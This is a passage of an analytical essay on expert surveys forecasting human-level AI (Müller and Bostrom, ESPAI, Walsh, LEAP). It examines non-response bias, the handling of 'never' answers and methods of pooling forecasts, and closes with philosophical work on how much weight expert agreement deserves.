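These figures are far below 70% because the upper extreme is implausible. It would be right only if the 163 people who replied without ticking "never" were the only such people on the list. All 39 participants in the AGI conferences who didn't reply would then have to be people who thought HLMI would probably never arrive. The lower extreme is nearly as implausible, since it requires every sceptic on the list to have replied, and Dreyfus, who was one of them, did not.

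Nobody has measured how much less often sceptics reply, so choosing a row in the table is a matter of judgement. A factor of two or three is believable for this survey. The AGI group replied at more than twice the rate of the most-cited authors and more than six times the rate of the Greek association, so closeness to the subject and to the surveyors evidently made a large difference. Differences of opinion within a group should usually matter less than these differences between groups. A factor of sixteen, which would raise the share to the 41% found in the AI@50 poll, is very hard to believe.

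Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, because only seven people answered "never". A true share of 8% among people willing to reply could have produced the observed 4.1% by chance. If sceptics also replied at half the rate of others, the share among everyone invited would be about 15%.

### What ESPAI did about non-response

ESPAI's surveyors had more money and made more effort. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from six publication venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Emails to 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed, leaving 18,459, and 2,778 people replied.

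The researchers first tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to one twentieth of the addresses and nothing to another twentieth. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so the pay was good, and people could answer for the money without having a strong opinion about AI.

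The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. It included some of the surveyors' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, which could have hinted at their interest in risk, but it revealed much less than Müller and Bostrom's letter had.

Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) left without answering anything. Of the rest, 95% finished it. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

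Grace and colleagues then looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They found these differences:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common, though they were only about one in ten of either group.
- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.
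- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

These gaps matter only where the groups' views differed, and mostly they didn't. Neither citations nor time in the field significantly affected the expected date of HLMI. Women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, whether good or bad. The clearest difference in dates was that respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

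By the formula, that gap has little effect on the result. About 39% of those who answered the HLMI question had studied in Asia. If people who studied in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, their true share is about 46%. Correcting for the missing 7 points would move the forecast earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or less than one year.

However, the comparison covers only traits found in public records, such as sex, seniority, region and employer. Researchers who match on all of these can still disagree completely about whether general intelligence is possible, and the records don't show which of them are sceptical.

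### The dispute over the 15%

Grace (2024) presented the results on an online forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, where a reader writing as "lilly" objected to the response rate. The reader argued that many AI researchers are not very worried about AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. Low response rates are common in expert surveys, but lilly thought this did not excuse a low rate in a survey with such loaded content and generous pay. Some medical journals ask for response rates above 60% or 65%. The reader estimated that payments to respondents totaled about $138,000 and suggested inviting a random 4,000 people instead and offering each of them $100.

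Grace replied that the invitation had not been so specific about the topic, and that a $100 offer the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate. lilly found that hard to believe, and it is also hard to reconcile with the $50 trial, unless people suspected that an unexpected offer of $100 from strangers was a fraud.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how large the bias could be. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. He estimated that if people with that view were three times as likely to respond, the true share would be about 20%. But he thought a threefold effect implausibly large and would have been surprised even by a twofold one, because the invitation was about progress in AI and was only indirectly related to views on risk. If such a loose connection could double the response rate, many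 other traits should have equally large effects, and they can't all. The largest demographic differences in response rates were around 1.5 times, so he suggested that the true share might be 30% or 50%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view.

In 2025 Grace defended the survey at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. By that standard, a 15% response rate is respectable. In 2022 she had tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as invitations with no logo. Each version had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders,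 so the logos of groups known for worrying about AI didn't seem to attract extra replies. She notes that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

Her best argument that concern about AI didn't skew the results uses the respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about the subject, yet their median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of all respondents had thought "a great deal" about those effects, and 7.6% had thought that much about when such machines would arrive, so enthusiasts and campaigners can't have made up much of the sample.

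In 2024 Grace's team gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why, and 12 used it. Two declined because they expected such research to increase support for slowing AI down and draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. AI Impacts takes this as a hint that opinion might account for about 10% of refusals, but doubts the share is that high. Grace concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and says one way to measure it would be to pay some people much more than $50 to respond.

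The defence is convincing for the median answer about risk. The bias would have to be large to bring a median of 5% close to zero, and the critics did not say how large. Meeting a 60% response threshold wouldn't have settled the matter either. If 60% of those invited had responded and 4.1% of them had answered "never", the share of everyone invited who held that view could still be anything from 2.5% to 42.5%.

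### Does the defence cover "never"?

When some people don't answer a survey, the median answer can stay almost the same while the share who say "never" changes a lot. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% of respondents dropped out early and another 5% skipped the last question on extinction. The true median would then be what now looks like the 45th percentile, which is still a 5% chance of extinction. But suppose that 9 of every 100 respondents believe high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will never arrive, and that 5 of those 9 drop out. The surveyors would find 4 sceptics among the remaining 95 people, so the sceptics' share would fall from 9% to 4.2%, while the median date would hardly move.

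The vague invitation also offers less protection here, because it hid the questions about extinction but still revealed that the survey was about the future of AI. A researcher who thinks such forecasts are nonsense could decline for that reason alone. The small share of enthusiasts is reassuring about over-representation. If we removed all 7.6% of respondents who had thought a great deal about timing, and none of them was a sceptic, a "never" share of 4.1% would rise only to 4.4%. But analysing the people who answered can't show how many sceptics declined.

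The 2023 survey may also have lost sceptics after they started it, because someone who thinks a milestone will never be reached can't say how many years it will take. The most-skipped question asked for the number of years until machines could do the job of an AI researcher, and nearly 10% of those who saw it left it blank. Across all the milestones, Grace and colleagues discarded 568 of 17,793 answers (3.2%) as incomplete. Most of those probably had nothing to do with "never", but the share is nearly as large as the one we are trying to measure.

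Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" into the box for years. Grace and colleagues changed these answers to 100,000,000 years and did not report how many there were, but the averages that Adamczewski published allow a rough estimate. About 875 people gave years for HLMI at fixed probabilities. Their mean answer for a 90% probability was 457,000 years, so their answers add up to almost exactly 400 million years, about what four answers of "never" would produce. This assumes that Adamczewski used the changed answers, which the total suggests because it is so close to a whole multiple of 100 million. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could check this estimate.

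By this count, about 0.5% of ESPAI respondents typed "never" for HLMI at the 90% mark, while 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked it. ESPAI's milestone is more demanding, so if anything we would expect more "never" answers. The difference is most likely because ESPAI had no "never" box, so a sceptic might have typed 1,000 or left the space blank. More sceptics may also have declined to take ESPAI, but this is a weaker explanation because its invitation was less likely to offend them.

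Christiano's benchmark is still a sensible starting point. If opinion changes the response rate by no more than 1.5 times, Müller and Bostrom's 4.1% corresponds to a true share between about 3% and 6%. But Christiano was discussing views on risk and an invitation that didn't mention risk. Müller and Bostrom's invitation mentioned superintelligence, which is exactly why Dreyfus refused. A twofold or threefold effect is therefore more plausible in their case, and a share of 8% to 11% among the people they invited is quite possible.

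AI Impacts' guess about refusals leads to a similar figure. Suppose that 10% of the people who ignored the 2023 ESPAI did so because of their opinions, and that all of them would have answered "never", along with 4.1% of everyone else. With 85% not responding, the overall share answering "never" would be about 12%. Assuming that the whole 10% would have answered "never" is generous, since neither of the two people who gave such reasons in 2024 mentioned thinking that AGI was impossible.

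A short follow-up would be more useful than any of these calculations. A surveyor could pick a few hundred non-respondents at random, pay them well, and ask only whether machines will ever do most human jobs as well as people. If sceptics tended to decline the original survey, they are more likely to answer one ten-second question than to respond to another reminder about a questionnaire they dislike.

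### A lower response rate, and a guest list

Grace compares ESPAI with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues. By her account, the 2025 survey was 53% larger and had a response rate of 4%. She adds that O'Donovan and colleagues don't appear to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and that they apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. A response rate of 4% instead of ESPAI's 15% raises the share not responding in the formula from 0.85 to 0.96, so the same difference of opinion would produce a bias only 13% larger. If her account is right, the lack of any check for bias is the bigger weakness, because readers have nothing from which to estimate how far respondents and non-respondents differ.

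A small survey from February 2026 has a different problem, because the organisers of a summit on existential security questioned only their own attendees. They describe these attendees as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, and published the answers of the 59 who consented. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent expected an even chance of AGI by 2033, and the latest date anyone gave was 2045. The median probability given for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

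All 59 gave a year for the even chance, so none answered "never". The question asked for a year, which doesn't encourage that answer, but who was invited probably matters more. People who think AGI is impossible, or centuries away, seldom become leaders in AI safety, and the organisers say their sample probably leans towards people who already believed these risks deserved dedicated work. A perfect response rate would not have changed that, because the formula for non-response bias covers only the people invited. The 2033 date is good evidence of what this group expects, but it can't be compared directly with the 2047 date from the 2023 ESPAI, which comes from a much broader group answering a question about every task.

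## What happens when specialists and others are pooled

When surveyors combine the replies into one figure, that figure depends on how many specialists and how many others replied. It also depends on how the surveyors treat answers of "never", which they have done in several ways.

### The weight of the AGI group

Among all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. The AGI conference participants, who gave 72 of the 170 replies, had the same median. The medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050, eight to ten years later than the pooled median.

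The simple average of the four group medians is 2047. This average gives each group the same weight, so 26 members of the Greek association count for as much as 72 AGI researchers. The 2040 date is the median answer of everyone who replied, so groups that are large or keen to take part count for more. Neither date estimates what AI researchers in general believe, because nobody chose the four groups to represent the field in proportion. In their summary, Müller and Bostrom put the even chance "around 2040-2050", which fits the groups better than either single year.

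The group medians also show roughly what the pool would look like without the AGI researchers. In each of the other three groups, at least half of those who gave a date chose 2048 or later, and at least half chose 2050 or earlier. The same is true of the three groups combined, so their median must lie between 2048 and 2050. Finding the exact year would require the individual answers. Without the AGI researchers, the mean would rise from 2081 to about 2087.

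The AGI group has much more influence on some answers than on others. The last column of this table gives the range of medians in the other three groups, and the median of any pool of those three must fall within that range.

| Question | AGI group | All respondents | The other three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2022 | 2022 | 2020 to 2024 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2040 | 2040 | 2048 to 2050 |
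| Year with a 90% chance | 2065 | 2075 | 2070 to 2093 |
| Chance that machines greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI | 90% | 75% | 50% to 60% |

At the 10% mark, the AGI researchers were not the earliest group. The largest difference is in the last row. Without the AGI group, the probability that superintelligence follows HLMI fairly soon is close to 50%, whereas a reader who saw only the pooled 75% would think that experts expect it. The average probability of an existential catastrophe also falls, from 18% for all respondents to about 12% without the AGI group. Among the most-cited authors it was 8%.

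### When outsiders expect HLMI sooner

The AI researcher Toby Walsh thought that AGI researchers were predisposed to expect HLMI early, and pointed out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents were leading experts in AI. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reports a survey that he ran in January and February 2017 to see whether other specialists would be more cautious. He questioned three groups:

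- 200 authors from two leading AI conferences
- 101 roboticists, who were either authors from a leading robotics conference or Fellows of a professional society
- 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public

Walsh recruited the readers through an article on the site about Libratus, a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. The article also discussed a report on which jobs machines could take over, and ended by inviting readers to contribute to the "wisdom of the crowd" by filling in the survey. The respondents weren't a cross-section of the public, because they had chosen to read about a machine beating humans and then wanted to give their own opinion. The site's readers are generally well educated (85% have a degree) and fairly rich, and Walsh assumed that most of them were not experts in AI or robotics.

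Everyone first judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. They then answered Müller and Bostrom's question about HLMI, with the same definition, by choosing 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100 or never. Walsh estimated each group's median by interpolating between these dates.

| | AI authors | Roboticists | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for a 10% chance of HLMI | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
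| Median year for a 50% chance | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| Median year for a 90% chance | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |
| Average number of occupations at risk, out of 70 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 36.5 |

Nobody could choose 2109 or 2118, the specialists' dates for a 90% chance, so these years are inexact and depend on the date Walsh assigned to "after 2100". But the readers clearly expected HLMI sooner than the specialists did, by more than two decades for a 50% chance. They also thought more occupations were at risk. This fits the pattern across the whole survey, where people who expected HLMI later tended to think fewer occupations were at risk.

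Adding other people to a group of specialists can therefore move the forecast in either direction. Adding other AI researchers and philosophers to the AGI researchers makes the average date later in Müller and Bostrom's survey, while adding the readers makes it earlier in Walsh's. The two specialist medians in Walsh's survey average 2063, and including the readers as a third equal group lowers the average to 2055. If every reply counted equally, the readers would make up 65% of the pool and could make the date even earlier. Widening the pool in 2017 to correct for specialists' optimism would have made the forecast more optimistic.

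This doesn't contradict the idea that optimists are more likely to enter the field, because that idea compares specialists with outsiders who know just as much about AI, and the readers presumably knew far less. Walsh's own explanation, that specialists are more aware of technical obstacles such as common-sense reasoning and handling objects, is plausible. But the way he recruited readers could have produced at least part of the gap. They had just read an article about a striking success for AI and the jobs it threatened, and the specialists had not come to the survey through that article. Walsh could have tested this by asking the same questions of people who had been reading about something else.

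Walsh's specialists were also more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, whose median was 2050. He expected AI researchers outside AGI to be cautious, but the most-cited authors were outside AGI too. The list of dates may explain some of the difference. The treatment of "never" answers may also matter, because Müller and Bostrom left them out and Walsh doesn't say what he did with them.

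### Where "never" goes in the arithmetic

Leaving out "never" makes little difference when few people give that answer. At the 50% mark, Müller and Bostrom took the median date given by the 163 people who chose one. Counting the 7 "never" answers as later than any date would move the median three or four places later in the ordered list of answers.

When asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%, 28 of the 170 respondents answered "never", and the reported median of 2075 leaves them out. If "never" is counted as later than any date, the median moves 14 places later, to about the 60th percentile of the 142 people who gave a date. The published tables don't show which year that is, but it can't be earlier than 2075 and is probably later. The finding that experts see a 90% chance by 2075 therefore describes only those who think the chance will ever reach 90%.

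ESPAI's surveyors kept "never" answers in the data by replacing them with numbers. In the 2022 round, Grace and colleagues changed "never" or "infinity" to the latest year that any other respondent had given, so a sceptic's recorded answer depended on someone else's. In 2023 they used 100 million years instead, and they report that the exact size of this number did not affect their results.

The number that replaces "never" has little effect on the result because Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities rather than years. Someone who expects to wait 10,000 years for HLMI thinks there is almost no chance of it by 2050, and so does someone who expects to wait 100 million, so either answer adds almost nothing to the average probability for 2050. The number would matter greatly if they had averaged years. Suppose that 99 people say 20 years and one says "never". Replacing "never" with 10,000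 years gives an average of about 120 years, while replacing it with 100 million years gives an average of about a million.

### Averaging the curves

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers gave them that person's approximate probability for every year. They then averaged everyone's probabilities year by year:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI will exist by year t, and n is the number of people. If three people give 10%, 40% and 70% for 2040, the pooled probability for 2040 is their average, 40%. The 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool, and this one gives everyone the same weight.

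A linear pool lets a minority of firm sceptics limit how high the forecast can go. For example, two of eight respondents might put the chance of HLMI at zero for every future date, while the other six all give a 50% chance by 2045, 67% by 2060 and 90% by 2100. The pooled chance for any year is then three quarters of the figure the six give. It reaches 50% in 2060, because 0.75 × 67% is about 50%. It can never pass 75%, even if the six become certain, so there is no year in which the pooled chance reaches 90%.

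Other methods give different results from the same eight answers.

| Method | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the two sceptics | 2045 | 2100 |
| Take the median, counting "never" as later than every date | 2045 | 2100 |
| Average the probabilities | 2060 | None |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds | None | None |

For the last method, the surveyor turns each probability into odds, multiplies the eight odds together and takes the eighth root. If one person gives odds of zero, the result is zero regardless of the other seven answers.

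If a share s of the pool gives a probability of zero for every date, the pool's average reaches a probability p only when the others' average reaches p/(1 − s). With 4% of the pool at zero, the others have to reach 52% before the pool reaches 50%, which makes little difference. But they have to reach 94% before the pool reaches 90%, and the rise from 90% to 94% could take much longer, because people's curves often rise slowly near the top.

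Most people who tick "never" do so only at the 90% mark, so few are as absolute as the two in the example. The counts of "never" at the three marks place each of Müller and Bostrom's respondents in a range of probabilities that HLMI will arrive, such as 50% to 90%, and so set limits on the sample's average. That average would be 82% if everyone held the lowest probability in their range and 96% if everyone held the highest. On average, then, respondents gave a chance of between 4% and 18% that HLMI will never arrive. This range summarizes the sample's doubt better than any single count because it uses all three.

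ESPAI's gamma curves lose some of this milder doubt. Suppose somebody answers 20 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. A gamma curve that matches the first two answers will pass 90% within a few centuries.

### The reanalysis of ESPAI

In December 2024 AI Impacts announced a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, in which Adamczewski tested how much such choices matter. Replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones that passed through all three of each person's answers barely changed the combined forecast. A gamma curve can match only two of the three answers exactly, and when the fit was poor it often ignored the third. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the gamma curve showed 99.98%. But most of the original fits were acceptable.

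The method of combining the curves mattered more. Adamczewski preferred the median probability for each year to the average. He also merged the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations (full automation of labour), giving the two questions equal weight although more than twice as many people had answered the first.

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
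| Average of probabilities, tasks only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Average of probabilities, occupations only | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median of probabilities, tasks and occupations merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculated 50% date for occupations is six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 is a real case of the effect in the eight-person example. By 2500, most respondents' curves put the full automation of labour close to certain, but a sizeable minority of curves were still low enough to keep the average below 80% for another three centuries. The median is largely unaffected by how doubtful such a minority is. Once more than half of the curves are above 80%, the median is too, whether the rest are at 70% or at zero. Using the median therefore makes the forecast look more confident. In the merged forecast, only 55 years separate a 20% chance from an 80% chance, compared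 with 79 years in the average for tasks and nearly 800 in the average for occupations.

Neither method is clearly better. The average reflects the sceptics' views, but a few badly thought-out answers can move its later dates by centuries. The median protects against that but hides the sceptics' views. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same result whether one combines people's probabilities or their dates.

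He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people answer 1% and 10%, it produces about 3.2%, and if the first person changes to 0.1%, it drops to about 1.0%. The ordinary average only drops from 5.5% to 5.05%. But many respondents had typed exactly 0% or 100%, so he couldn't use the method without first replacing those answers with less extreme ones. He found that the ordinary average gives roughly the same result as the geometric mean does when every probability below 10% is raised to 10% and every one above 90% is lowered to 90%. He thought that was a severe limit, since the survey included explicit questions about the 10% and 90% marks.

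Any of these methods can produce a figure that few respondents believe. Adamczewski found that probabilities for the full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so an average near 50% would not show that respondents thought the chances were about even. His summary therefore includes the range of opinion. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, a quarter of the respondents' curves were below 1% and another quarter were above 60%.

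Even the well-known date of 2047 for HLMI combines the answers of people given fixed probabilities with the much later answers of people given fixed years. If Grace and colleagues had given everyone in the survey fixed probabilities, the date would have been about 2040 with the same respondents.

### LEAP's three groups

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by reporting each group's answers separately. It began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and asks it new questions about once a month. The panel started with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The Institute weights the public's answers to match the US population.

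The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the eighth round, in April and May 2026. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, assuming it does.

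The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of 80%. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts also gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and 75% by 2065, again assuming that it happens before 2100.

The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI has arrived, so its closeness to ESPAI's 2047 doesn't show that the experts agree closely. The panel put the chance of such agreement at 80%, which makes the overall chance by 2050 80% of 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, somewhere between 2050 and 2065, perhaps around 2057. (This is approximate, because the Institute took the median of each answer separately.) The remaining 20% includes not only the chance that AGI never arrives, but also the chance that it arrives after 2100 or that most of the panel refuses to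 recognise it.

The Institute's summary doesn't include the public's forecast for AGI, but it does include their forecast on a related question. METR, a research group, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete. The Institute asked when a system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster gave this an even chance of happening by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

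The public also expected AI to matter less. Panelists forecast AI's level in 2040 on a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among people who had also answered the question in 2025, the average was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. Since 2025, the average had risen by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and only 0.07 for the public.

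The outsiders in LEAP expected slower progress than the experts, whereas Walsh's readers expected faster progress. Views may have changed in the nine years between the surveys, and the questions differed. The recruitment also differed in a way that fits the results. Walsh found his readers through an article about AI, while the Institute weighted its public group to resemble a whole country. If the Institute had pooled every reply, the public would have outnumbered the experts by about four to one, and LEAP's forecasts would have looked considerably more cautious. Adding superforecasters doesn't always shift the results in the same direction either. In the first three rounds, in 2025, they tended to expect less progress than the experts where the two groups differed, but by the eighth they gave slightly earlier dates.

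### Forecasting the panel instead of the event

LEAP's first report, in 2025, led to a dispute about what its percentages meant. The Institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The Institute reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

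A forum post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. It gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano in Iceland has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so a person who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer about 100%, while one who thinks it is 49% likely should answer about 0%, and neither answer reveals the person's probability.

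The post also criticised the scenarios because even "slow progress" included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs of around eight hours, so panelists had no option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author also defended using predicted votes, which makes it possible to reward accurate answers to questions with no clear-cut outcome, but agreed that the report should have explained the method better. By early December the Institute had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

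That correction was right, although in one case the two readings give the same number. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that by 2030 everyone will agree on whether it has happened. The share of votes for "rapid" will then be either 100% or 0%, and the probability-weighted average is 23%. A panelist who reports that average is in effect reporting a probability. But another panelist might be certain that opinion will be divided, with 23% choosing "rapid". A third might share the first panelist's beliefs but report the most likely share, which is 0%. The Institute couldn't tell from the answers which of these a panelist had in mind.

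The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because it asks for the *probability* that more than half of the panel will agree. An answer of 80% is therefore a real probability, but it is about the panel's opinion, not directly about AGI. Someone might give a high probability despite believing AGI is impossible, because they expect a good imitation to convince most panelists, or a low one despite being sure AGI will exist, because they expect the panel to keep arguing about whether it meets the definition. The Institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so for nearly all the dates people gave, there may be no panel left to vote.

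## How much weight specialists should get

LEAP reports each group's answers separately, so readers have to decide how far to trust each one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied a general version of this problem, in which a novice has to choose between experts who disagree. In *Experts*, he describes an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can use them to answer new questions. A field's primary questions are the ones its researchers most want to answer. Its secondary questions concern the existing evidence and arguments, and what leading researchers make of them. Someone can know all about the secondary questions and still be wrong about the primary ones, and Goldman is willing to call that person an expert in a weak sense.

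Whether people can engineer general intelligence is a primary question that nobody has settled. Many AI researchers, cognitive scientists and philosophers are experts on it in the weak sense, but an outsider can't yet tell which of them, if any, are experts in the strong sense.

### How an outsider can recognise an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
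2. Agreement from other experts
3. Other experts' assessments of them, including degrees and similar credentials
4. Signs of interests or bias
5. Their track records

Novices can rarely judge an expert's argument, because they can't check its premises or how well they support the conclusion. But they can follow the debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a quick and polished speaker may only be a practised debater. In the AGI debate, for example, few people can check van Rooij and colleagues' proof that human-like behaviour is intractable to learn, but anyone can look up whether the team has answered Guerzhoy's objection to it.

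Credentials show that someone has mastered a field's accepted methods and facts. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that a person understands present systems, but no university certifies people in predicting what machines will do in 2060. The risk analyst Roger Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good expert forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. If so, the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey deserve no extra weight on dates merely for being cited.

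Goldman illustrates bias with a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can often find out who pays an expert, but a bias that affects a whole discipline is harder to detect, because the other experts who might confirm or correct an opinion have the same bias. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders.

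He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can check some answers in a field they don't understand, because some statements become easy to check with time. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that they have some expertise without knowing how they do it.

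A prediction that HLMI will exist by 2050 will also become easy to check, but the claim that it will never exist could be proved false at any time and could not be confirmed. Sceptics who are right can therefore build a record only on narrower claims, such as what a particular method will fail to do by a given year. Until HLMI arrives or the optimists' dates pass, an outsider has to judge both sides by how they did on related questions.

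### Whether numbers count

Since the other evidence is thin, it is tempting to count how many experts are on each side. Goldman objects that a guru with a thousand followers who believe whatever he says is no more credible than a guru without any. He uses Bayes' theorem to show why. When you learn that an expert X believes a hypothesis H, you should multiply your odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

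When you learn that a second expert Y agrees, you multiply again, by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

Suppose that X would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The first ratio is then 4, so someone who started at even odds should now think H 80% likely. If Y is equally reliable and works independently, the second ratio is also 4, and the probability rises to 94%. If Y believes whatever X believes, the second ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if Y only sometimes follows X but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

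On this view, a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. Goldman says he would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, reviews a later book by Coady and finds its argument on this point persuasive. The argument relies on meta-expertise, the ability to tell who has expertise. Even if most climate scientists accepted human-caused climate change only because they trusted a few colleagues, their choice of those colleagues over the dissenters would still be significant, because they are good judges of whom to trust in their field.

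Goldman's formula can account for followers who are good at choosing whom to follow. They are more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong, so the second ratio is above 1. The practical disagreement is therefore about how many followers choose carefully.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument using three about equally good students in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give the other, but Chad copied Beth. If Chad first checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable, Lackey thinks his agreement adds some support. If he copied blindly, his opinion adds nothing, but Lackey says someone who forms beliefs so irrationally is not Beth's equal as a thinker. She therefore concludes that an equally good thinker's opinion still counts for something when it depends on another's.

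Barnett replies with a case in which everyone thinks carefully but the number of people on each side still doesn't matter. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people judge it by the chickens' strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an outsider should think the two equally likely, because the conflict is between two equally reliable methods. Barnett holds that an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you had already heard.

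Forecasts of HLMI could easily work in the same way. If a thousand researchers all extrapolate the same trend in computing power, their forecasts provide no more evidence than one would. The predictability test also helps with the AGI conferences. We can predict fairly safely that people who attend them won't answer "never", so we learn little when they don't. We would learn much more from an AGI researcher who did answer "never", or from a long-standing critic who stopped doing so.

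### What a hundred similar opinions are worth

Philosophers have similarly disputed whether majorities matter when they disagree. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* points out that neither side had estimated how much a majority's evidence is weakened when its members' opinions depend on each other. For an average of numerical estimates, a standard formula gives the effect of dependence.

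Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has a variance of σ², a measure of its typical size squared, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. When we add the n errors together, the individual variances contribute nσ² and the correlations between pairs contribute n(n − 1)rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

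For independent people r is zero, so the variance is just σ²/n. The n correlated people are therefore worth as many independent people as

n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With a correlation of only 0.1, the opinions of a hundred people are worth 100/10.9, or about 9 independent ones. Those of a thousand people are worth 9.9, and no number is worth more than 10, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows.

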